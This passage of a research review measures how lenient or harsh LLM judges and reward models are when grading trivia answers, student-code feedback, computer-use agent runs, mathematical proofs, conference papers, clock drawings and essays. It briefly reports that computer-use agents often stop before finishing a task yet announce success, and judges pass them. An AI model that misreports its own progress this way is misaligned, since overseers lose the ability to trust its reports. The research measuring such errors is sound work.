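The judges' mistakes also clustered on incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" for Edward VI. The human markers had a written rule that incomplete answers are wrong, but the judges' short prompt did not include it, so some of this leniency may be a disagreement about what counts as correct. However, longer prompts with detailed guidelines only slightly improved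 the best judges' agreement with people.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the opposite disagreement. An LLM judge and two of the paper's authors marked answers to legal questions against official answers. The judge sometimes rejected correct but underspecified answers that the humans accepted. False rejections made up 10.8% of all verdicts and false acceptances 0.9%, which gives a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 97%. Whether a judge appears lenient or strict can therefore depend on how people have decided to grade underspecified answers.

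### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues set a harder task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. To judge well, a model has to work out what the student intended, what the program does instead, and whether the suggested repair would help. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, just under 6,000 items, and found 453 invalid because they gave incorrect advice or referred to code that did not exist.

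Most of the judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%).

| | TPR | TNR | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | False acceptances, of all items | False rejections, of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge at 96% and 25% | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.95 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 | 0.74 | 3.5% | 15.0% |

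Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at telling valid feedback from invalid and was less lenient, but it still passed nearly half of the invalid items. A developer who only counted its mistakes would call it harsh, though, because valid feedback was so common that wrongly rejecting even a moderate share of it produced a great many mistakes.

The judges' assessments of the same work also differed widely. Experts found 92.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Most estimates across the models were too high.

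These results cover one subject and one kind of work, and the TNR figures are based on only 453 items. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges did not follow the required output format. If judges were more likely to break the format on difficult items, the published rates would be slightly off. Neither problem could plausibly account for a TNR as low as 25%.

### Computer-using agents

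The benchmark by Sun and colleagues tests newer judges on a more even mix of good and bad work, with 440 successful runs and 579 failed ones. Agents built on four families of models carried out tasks on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and all three agreed on 75% of the runs. Senior reviewers settled the rest together. The annotators failed any answer that the agent had guessed or recalled when it should have looked it up, even if the answer was right. The judges' prompt contained the same rule, so a hidden difference in standards is less likely to explain disagreements between judges and annotators here than in the trivia test.

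Each judge received the agent's written thoughts and actions, along with the last five screenshots, and returned a verdict. Sun and colleagues also selected a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of these were failures. The table shows P<sub>+</sub> calculated from the rates they published.

| Judge | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | P<sub>+</sub>, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs | P<sub>+</sub>, hard runs |
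|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.00 | 98.8% | 1.5% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 0.91 | 90.7% | 17.2% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 0.89 | 90.7% | 45.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 0.60 | 66.3% | 67.7% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.56 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 0.40 | 47.7% | 64.6% | 0.40 |
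| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 0.22 | 30.2% | 77.3% | 0.25 |

Twenty-three of the 27 judges had a higher TPR than TNR on the full set. The four exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 err in opposite directions although both come from Anthropic, so the developer alone does not determine whether a judge is lenient.

In a typical false acceptance, the agent stops before reaching the goal but announces success. Sun and colleagues found that verdicts depend much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, which helps explain why judges miss these cases. They also write that passing unfinished tasks accounts for at least 48% of every judge's errors. This cannot be true of GPT-5.2, because its error rates imply about 45 false acceptances of any kind and about 119 false rejections.

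On the hard runs, the gap between TPR and TNR widens sharply for the lenient judges. GPT-4o's gap grows from 28 points to 74, which Sun and colleagues describe as a growing leniency bias. But P<sub>+</sub> barely moves for most of the judges in the table, while P<sub>c</sub>, the ability to tell good runs from bad, falls from 0.66 to 0.08 for GPT-4o, from 0.65 to 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.80 to 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each judge seems to err in a particular direction when it can't tell whether a run is good, which happens more often on hard runs.

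This fits the earlier prediction that any pressure towards acceptance would matter most in doubtful cases. It fits pressure towards rejection equally well, since GPT-5.2 rejects 70% of the successful hard runs, so we can't infer from it why a judge leans towards accepting or rejecting. The hard subset also contains only about 86 successful runs, so each TPR has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

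The same bias appears outside this benchmark. Sun and colleagues ran their judges on three older benchmarks whose tasks come with human-written checking programs. On desktop tasks, even the best judges often disagreed with the programs, mainly by passing runs that the programs failed. The programs also make mistakes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are a demanding test because one wrong step can invalidate an argument that reads well. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Seven LLM judges scored the same proofs using a marking scheme that the experts had revised.

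The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the most reliable judge, but it still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Its overall pass rate of 74.1% implies that it also wrongly failed about 9% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and wrongly failed 12.3% of the sound ones, the highest rate of wrongly failed proofs among the seven judges.

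Some of these false acceptances are small scoring errors. The scale assigned 0.75 to proofs that are mostly right but contain a serious gap, so a judge that gave such a proof 0.9 would count as having passed a bad one. But the same pattern appeared when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a plain pass or fail, so the scale doesn't fully explain it.

Gonzalez and colleagues also found that leniency varies by field. Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs in combinatorics 0.36 points higher than the experts did, while DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs in complex analysis about 0.15 points lower. They suggest that judges reward rigorous-looking arguments in combinatorics and, in complex analysis, mark down proofs that omit steps experts take for granted. Part of the pattern may instead come from how many proofs in each field were sound. A judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's two error rates will pass more proofs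 than the experts do in any field where fewer than about 81% of the proofs are sound, and fewer where the share is higher. The models that wrote the proofs did very well in complex analysis and often failed in combinatorics, so a judge with the same error rates in every field would look lenient in combinatorics and harsh in complex analysis.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts read each proof in full and separated fatal errors from easily repaired slips. The proofs were unusually hard to judge because the team had kept those on which a checking model gave different verdicts across repeated attempts. Six of the judges also appear in the computer-use benchmark.

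| Judge | TPR, proofs | TNR, proofs | P<sub>+</sub>, proofs | P<sub>+</sub>, computer-use runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 95.2% | 38.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.51 | 0.22 |

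Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge of computer-use runs and close to even-handed on them, but it was the most lenient judge of proofs. GPT-5.2 was severe on computer-use runs and even-handed on proofs. A judge's tendency to be lenient or severe is fairly steady between the easy and hard cases of one task, but it can change a great deal from one task to another. Differences in prompts and settings between the two benchmarks may explain some of the change. If preference training made a model generally reluctant to fail work, that reluctance should show on both tasks, but Opus 4.8 showed little of it on computer-use runs.

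Kong and colleagues also checked whether the judges rejected proofs for the right reasons. When a rejection counted only if the judge had identified the real error, GPT-5.5's TNR fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. It had rejected nearly one in five unsound proofs on wrong or incomplete grounds. Of the 95 sound proofs it rejected in the error analysis, it rejected 94 because of conventional omissions, equivalent wording or harmless notation. Most of the unsound proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument, errors it seldom made in its own proofs.

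Mathematical ability seems to help judges catch errors. Kong and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and settings on both writing and judging proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems. Better proof-writers rejected more of the unsound proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the sound ones (−0.49). Weaker judges therefore probably pass some unsound proofs because they can't find the error. The exact correlations are unreliable because the study used so few problems and counted GPT-5.5 twice, at different settings.

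*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary LLM judges missed the flaws in 10 invalid research proofs and rejected some of 11 valid ones because of imaginary gaps and standard notation. An agent that had to verify every step found all 10 flaws and approved 8 of the valid proofs, although a sample this small proves little.

### Proof-grading with a correct proof in hand

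A proof is easier to judge with a correct proof for reference, and benchmark designers often provide one. Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) did so for proofs in theoretical computer science in *TCS-BENCH*. Their grader calls Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, four times and passes a proof if at least three verdicts are favourable. It was right on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of them correct. Even if all of its mistakes were false acceptances, there were fewer than ten, so its TNR must be above 80%. Its accuracy may be overstated, because the paper calls these proofs held-out but also describes using an automatic procedure to improve the grader's prompt on what appears to be the same set.

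*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three cheap LLM judges on 1,000 attempts at olympiad-style problems, giving them a correct proof and a marking scheme for each attempt. Human graders had passed 85.5% of the attempts that all three judges passed, so about one unanimous pass in seven was wrong. On a sample of 200 attempts, two of the cheap judges agreed with human graders about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

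A given error rate does more damage when correct work is rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports using GPT-5 to mark 48 proofs of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, a TNR of 85%, which would be among the best figures in this section. But with no correct proofs in the set, all seven that it passed were wrong. Neither supplying a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts solved the problem. The experiment covers only two problems, but people who use models to search for rare solutions will face the same situation.

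### Leniency in newer models

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from testing older and newer judges on the same computer-use runs. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed 31% of the failed runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from spring 2026, passed 12% and 11%. On the hard subset, GPT-4o passed 83% of the failed runs, and the two newer models passed 32% and 30%, respectively. The newer judges are better at telling good runs from bad, and their mistakes are much closer to evenly split between passing bad runs and failing good ones.

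Not every recent judge has improved this much. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, passed 20% of all failed runs and 55% of the hard ones. Small models remain lenient too. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges were false acceptances.

A newer model may also pass more bad work than its predecessor and still be the better judge. GPT-5.5 passed 12% of the failed computer-use runs, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2, but it failed only 8% of the successful ones, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2. On proofs, GPT-5.5 improved in both respects, passing 27% of the unsound ones, down from 35% for GPT-5.2, and failing 21% of the sound ones, down from 33%. But its P<sub>+</sub> rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.56, so the improvement came from better mathematics rather than a stricter pass mark.

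## Inflated and bunched scores in peer review and other marking

Careful reviewers often disagree about whether a research paper deserves a 5 or a 7, and nobody can show which score is right the way an expert can point to the step that makes a proof unsound. Comparing a judge's scores with many human marks still shows which way it errs. Most judges overrate weak work. Many also underrate strong work, and in the two largest recent essay-marking studies, the judges were harsher on average than people.

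### Inflated scores for weak papers

Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, because some of them publish their reviews. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), several reviewers score each submission, and a senior reviewer, the area chair, recommends acceptance or rejection.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to two large conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's average score was 6.86, against 5.70 for the human reviewers. Papers that humans rated 2.5 or lower still got at least 3 from the model. ICLR's scale that year had no 2, so for ICLR papers this only means that the model never gave them the bottom score. The inflation was smaller for papers that humans rated higher. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 got about 2.5 points more from the model,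 while those at 7.5 got 0.3 points less.

The model gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers at least a 5, the level that nearly all accepted papers had reached with human reviewers. That count probably exaggerates the problem, because an ICLR score of 5 normally counts as a vote against acceptance. But the prompt told the model to be critical and included a reference paper for each score, so careless prompting doesn't explain the inflation. The model's possible exposure to the original reviews during training doesn't explain it either, because remembering them should have brought its scores closer to the human ones.

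*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave them 4.3 on average, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the open-weight models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL gave 7.9. These two models also scored rejected papers about as highly as accepted ones. The last column of the table counts reviews with phrases the prompt had not asked for, such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication".

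| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference | Reviews with strong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 44 of 192 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 47 of 50 (94%) |

The models' reviews were four to eight times as long as the human ones, which left more room for such phrases, so length alone could explain GPT-5's slightly higher rate. Llama's rate is probably too high for length to explain.

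GPT-5 gave high scores even though it found many of the papers' faults. Its ICLR reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by other reviewers. Most of that advantage came from the length of its reviews, but after adjusting for length GPT-5 still did about as well as a person. The judges in Song and colleagues' study showed a similar mismatch between their critiques and their scores.

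Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o, an older model, review 540 submissions to ICLR 2025, and it gave almost every one a 6 or a 7. For papers written without detectable LLM help, its scores were 1.6 points higher than those of human reviewers. In a separate sample of accepted papers, the difference was 0.7. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) likewise reports that LLM reviewers overrate borderline and weak submissions in particular.

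### Compression and a uniform upward shift

A judge's average mark can be too high because the judge adds about the same amount to every mark (a uniform upward shift) or because it pulls every mark towards one point on the scale (compression). Suppose human reviewers give four papers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. One judge adds a point to each score, and another moves each score halfway towards 7.

| Human score | Shifted judge | Error | Compressed judge | Error |
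|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 9 | +1 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Average: 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |

Both judges score one point too high on average, so their averages are the same here, but they would differ on a stronger set of papers. If humans had scored three papers 7, 8 and 9, the shifted judge would still average one point too high, while the compressed judge would average half a point too low.

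A compressed judge's score can be written as

s = c + b(h − c)

where h is the human score, c is the point towards which the judge pulls its marks, and b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the differences between papers that survives. The error, s − h, is (1 − b)(c − h), which is positive for work below c and negative for work above it. If the judge passes everything that scores at least t, it passes a paper whenever

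h ≥ c + (t − c)/b

For the judge in the table, c is 7 and b is 0.5. With a pass mark of 6, it accepts papers that humans scored as low as 5. With a pass mark of 8, it accepts only those that humans scored 9 or higher. The judge is lenient when the pass mark is below its centre and severe when the pass mark is above it.

Plotting a judge's errors against the human scores shows which fault it has. A uniform shift gives a flat line above zero, and compression gives a line that slopes down and crosses zero at c. GPT-5-mini's errors on the ICLR papers slope down, and a straight line through the two figures given above gives a b of about 0.3 and a c of about 7.

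Random error in the human scores can also produce a downward slope, even if the judge is perfect. Some papers get a very low score because their reviewers were unusually hard on them, and a perfect judge would rate those papers higher. Likewise, some of the top scores owe something to luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a human score is the paper's true quality plus a random error, then for each extra point in the human score a perfect judge's score rises on average by

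Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance. This ratio is also the correlation to expect between two equally reliable human markers. If their scores correlate at 0.5, a perfect judge will appear to compress the scale by half.

Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the work by one person's marks and measuring the judge's error against another's. The second person's random errors are unrelated to the sorting, so a judge whose marks are all shifted by the same amount shows the same average error at every quality level. Sharma, Joachims and Dean did this with published ICLR reviews, holding back one human review of each paper to indicate its quality. They compared the remaining human reviews with reviews whose vocabulary suggested help from an LLM. Where the held-back score was 3 or lower, the LLM-aided reviews scored papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher. The difference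 disappeared for better papers. Reviews written by GPT-4o alone also inflated weak papers' scores most when papers were sorted this way, so regression to the mean does not explain the pattern.

LLM-aided reviews are more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not the papers were written with LLM help. This can look like favouritism towards LLM-aided papers, which were nearly three times as common among the weakest submissions as among the strongest. In the raw averages, LLM-aided reviews appeared to give these papers an extra 0.38 points. When Sharma, Joachims and Dean compared reviews of the same paper, the extra fell to 0.10, which could be due to chance.

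Some favouritism may still exist where a model does all the writing. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an LLM reviewer scored machine-written papers above human-written ones on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and below them in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. The simulated researcher ran no experiments, so the machine-written papers reported predicted results. The reviewer also kept giving low scores to human-written papers that discussed risks or fairness, even after several revisions, although human judges found those papers valuable. How harshly the reviewer scored a paper therefore depended partly on what the paper said and how it was written.

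A stricter prompt can lower a judge's inflated scores without spreading them out. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to act as a tough evaluator, the share of papers that got an 8 fell from 50% to 7%, and the share that got a 6 rose from 32% to 73%. Those shares imply that the average fell from about 6.8 to 5.8, close to the human average for the full sample. However, the scores became more bunched.

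### Low scores for strong papers

Some newer models no longer inflate the scores of weak papers, though they still have trouble recognising the best ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models from early 2026 with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third chosen for oral presentation, the highest category in the sample. The table gives median scores.

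| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 scored orals lower than the human reviewers did, but their scores for posters and rejected papers did not differ significantly from the reviewers' scores. Gemini scored all three groups higher than the reviewers did, which looks more like an upward shift. All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but not orals from posters. None of them gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers gave both.

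Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the apparent harshness towards orals, because those papers were chosen partly for their high human scores. It cannot explain why the models failed to rank orals above posters. Such harshness would be easy to miss in ordinary use, because orals made up under 2% of the submissions and even a large error on them would barely change a model's average.

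GPT-4o was generous as a reviewer but strict as an area chair. Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave it all the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a decision on each. It accepted 19.1%, while the real area chairs had accepted 46.5%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted, so the model's choices were sound but its standard was much higher. The researchers suggest that the model may have lacked information about how the community uses the scale, where an 8 is officially only an "accept" but in practice marks a very good paper.

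Another difference between the two jobs is that a reviewer has to find a paper's weaknesses, whereas an area chair reads a list of them. If GPT-4o were simply reluctant to give bad news, it should have been generous in both.

### Central tendency in clinical scoring

Psychologists use the term "central tendency" for human raters' habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for it in models scoring the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing a given time, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The 597 drawings included about 100 at each level.

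GPT-5 gave 57 of the 97 level-0 drawings a score of 1, and 60 of the 100 level-5 drawings a score of 4. Some of this is unavoidable, because any error at the end of a scale must be towards the middle. But a specialised vision model, trained on scored drawings and subject to the same limit, made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of all drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

The errors at the two ends seem to have different causes. At the bottom, GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1, so it could often tell the two levels apart but gave the lowest score too rarely. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22% of the drawings that deserved it and to 26% of those that deserved a 4. These figures fit better with a model that could not tell a 4 from a 5 than with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it could recognise top-quality drawings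 but was reluctant to give them a 5.

Compression made most of these models severe at the cutoff used for screening. A score of 3 or lower counts as a sign of impairment, so the pass mark is 4, well above the middle of the scale. GPT-5.4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 55%, 69% and 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, but missed no more than 4% of those with lower scores. GPT-5 was more balanced, wrongly flagging 19% and missing 12%.

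Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on level-5 drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on level-0 drawings. Removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt did not help, so caution about medical questions is an unlikely cause. The same pattern appeared in a second set of drawings, from Thailand.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLHF may pass on human annotators' dislike of extreme ratings to models. Testing this would require comparing a model's scores before and after alignment, which they did not do. Their hypothesis also differs from the idea that preference training makes models agreeable, because an agreeable model should overrate poor drawings but has no reason to underrate good ones.

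### Essay marking

Models are often harsh when they mark essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven marked below the human reference, by an average of 23 to 189 points. Only Llama 3.3 70B marked above it, by 30 points. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays.

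The human marks used for comparison came from essay-correction websites, whose markers may have been generous. The result was even clearer in a second set of 1,400 English essays, marked by two trained raters. All 11 models were harsher than the raters on all four writing tasks. The models' marks were lower by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two raters differed by about 1%.

These results count against the idea that a warm manner learned in preference training should inflate essay grades most. Vennemeyer and colleagues' findings on excessive praise suggest this idea. However, the judges had to return scores without written reasoning, and rewording the English instructions changed which models were harshest, so a different prompt might produce milder marks.

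A model's severity can also change from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Every model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so a developer who looked only at the correlations would have missed these differences.

The models appeared to compress the Brazilian marks too, adding 62 points to the weakest fifth of essays and taking 216 from the strongest fifth. Because each of these essays had only one human score, regression to the mean must have exaggerated both figures. The English essays had two raters, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one rater's scores and measure the models' errors against the other's. Compression remained on two of the four tasks, was absent on the third, and reversed on the fourth, which asked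 for long narratives.

Other studies found no consistent harshness or leniency. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models marked Estonian school-leaving essays about as accurately as human raters, and that their scores always fell within the range of human scores. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), five models tended to inflate the coherence marks of 67 Italian university essays. Their agreement with the human marks was so low that it could have been due to chance.

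Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that language models marked harshly on average and also bunched their marks towards the middle. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and the paper reported results for the 608 that had not been used to choose the prompts. At every university, each model's average mark was lower than the human average, by between 0.8 and 4.2 points out of 100. But the three models' combined marks were 11.6 points too high for assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for those that had earned a First, the top class of British degree (70 or above).

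For every ten-point difference between two human marks, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. Each assignment had a single official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not use a second marker to rule out regression to the mean. But earlier studies of compulsory British psychology courses found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between markers. If those figures apply here, a perfect judge's marks would have differed by at least 4.7 points, so unreliable human marking cannot fully explain the models' smaller differences.

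Corsi and colleagues also tried to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude, the harshest of the three, reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Large errors remained at both ends of the scale because they ran in opposite directions, and adding a constant cannot correct both. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human marks then raised the average error to 7.6 points, because it magnified Claude's mistakes about individual assignments as well as the real differences between assignments.

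## Whether reward models score too generously

An LLM judge that passes a faulty proof has made an identifiable mistake. A reward model that gives the same proof a 4 has not, because its scores have no fixed zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same request. Adding any amount c(x) to the score of every answer to request x leaves that difference unchanged:

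[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Adding the same amount to a reward model's score for every answer to a request doesn't change which answers it prefers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amount can depend on the request. A raw score becomes lenient or strict only when someone sets a cut-off, for example by keeping every answer that scores above zero.

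### What the arbitrary zero affects

The added amount doesn't change how a developer ranks several answers to the same request. It also cancels out of the formula for policy optimization, because it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor. But it matters when someone compares scores across requests.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model. The team used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the answers in three preference datasets.

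| Dataset | Average score, preferred answers | Average score, rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

Judging by these averages, a filter that kept every answer scoring above zero would keep typical rejected answers from the first two datasets and discard typical preferred answers from the third. Some of the difference may reflect real quality, since the Arena answers were far longer, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Chang and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the datasets.

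Their own training also depended on where zero fell on the score scale. They penalised overlong answers only when the raw score was positive, so adding a constant to every score would have changed which answers they penalised.

The zero point of the scale also differs between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran several reward models on the same benchmark, RewardBench 2. The Skywork model that Chang and colleagues used gave the preferred answers an average score of 8.99, while a model made by the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) gave them 0.41, so a cut-off chosen for one model would make no sense for the other.

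### How wrong answers can score too high

A reward model can still favour wrong answers in a way that has nothing to do with its zero, by ranking them above correct ones. This happens when agreement, a confident tone or attractive formatting earns reward whether or not the answer is right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model can absorb a systematic preference of this kind and still fit the comparisons perfectly. In simplified form,

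r(right) − r(wrong) = q − b

where q is the reward that the right answer gains by being better and b is the reward that the wrong answer gains through its style. The wrong answer wins whenever b is greater than q. A moderate bias therefore makes little difference when an error is glaring, but it can reverse the ranking when the error is subtle.

The size of the gap between scores therefore matters as well as their order. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a reward model as a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect answer to the same request. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with no such margin. They compare two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. One was long, neatly formatted and wrong,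 with an invented "autumn hormone", and the other was short and correct. A reward model called FsfairX gave the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means only a 50.4% chance that people would prefer the wrong answer, but a developer who keeps just the higher-scoring answer would still keep the wrong one.

A single cut-off can fail even when the margin between right and wrong answers is large. Suppose the right and wrong answers score 5 and 3 on one request, and −1 and −3 on another. The margin is 2 on both, but a cut-off of 0 passes both answers to the first request and neither answer to the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, for uses that need a real measure of confidence. A layer that used only the score could not fix this example,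 because the wrong answer to the first request scores higher than the right answer to the second. Subtracting each request's average score would fix it, since both right answers would then score 1 and both wrong answers −1.

A cut-off can also be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, cites a test of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The model accepted only 2.0% of the incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, which gives a P<sub>+</sub> of about 0.05. The researchers made the incorrect answers by corrupting text, so natural errors might be harder to catch. A lower cut-off would have accepted more answers of both kinds, so these rates depend on the cut-off as well as the model.

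### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave early evidence that reward models favor confident wording. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, one better and one worse, and added a line to each answer stating its confidence from 0 to 10. The numbers were random, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), and did not reflect quality. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one of its pair. The models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had the high number and the better answer had the low one. Every reward model they tested had this bias, although it was weaker without an instruction asking for a confidence rating.

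Leng and colleagues also concluded that RLHF makes language models overconfident. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, before and after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. When Llama 3 8B answered without written reasoning, the error fell on four of six datasets because the model became more accurate. If the model was overconfident throughout, though, its average stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus this error, and that sum rose on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The rise is small, but there was little room for a larger one, since by the same calculation the model's average confidence was already at least 87% before RLHF.

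Fein and colleagues found that the bias persists in newer reward models and extends to ordinary hedging. They tested five models, four of them near the state of the art, on answers that either stated a choice flatly or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer made the models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose it over a flat incorrect answer. Skywork-Llama-8B, then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, gave the hedged correct answer the higher score on only 26.5% of grade-school math questions.

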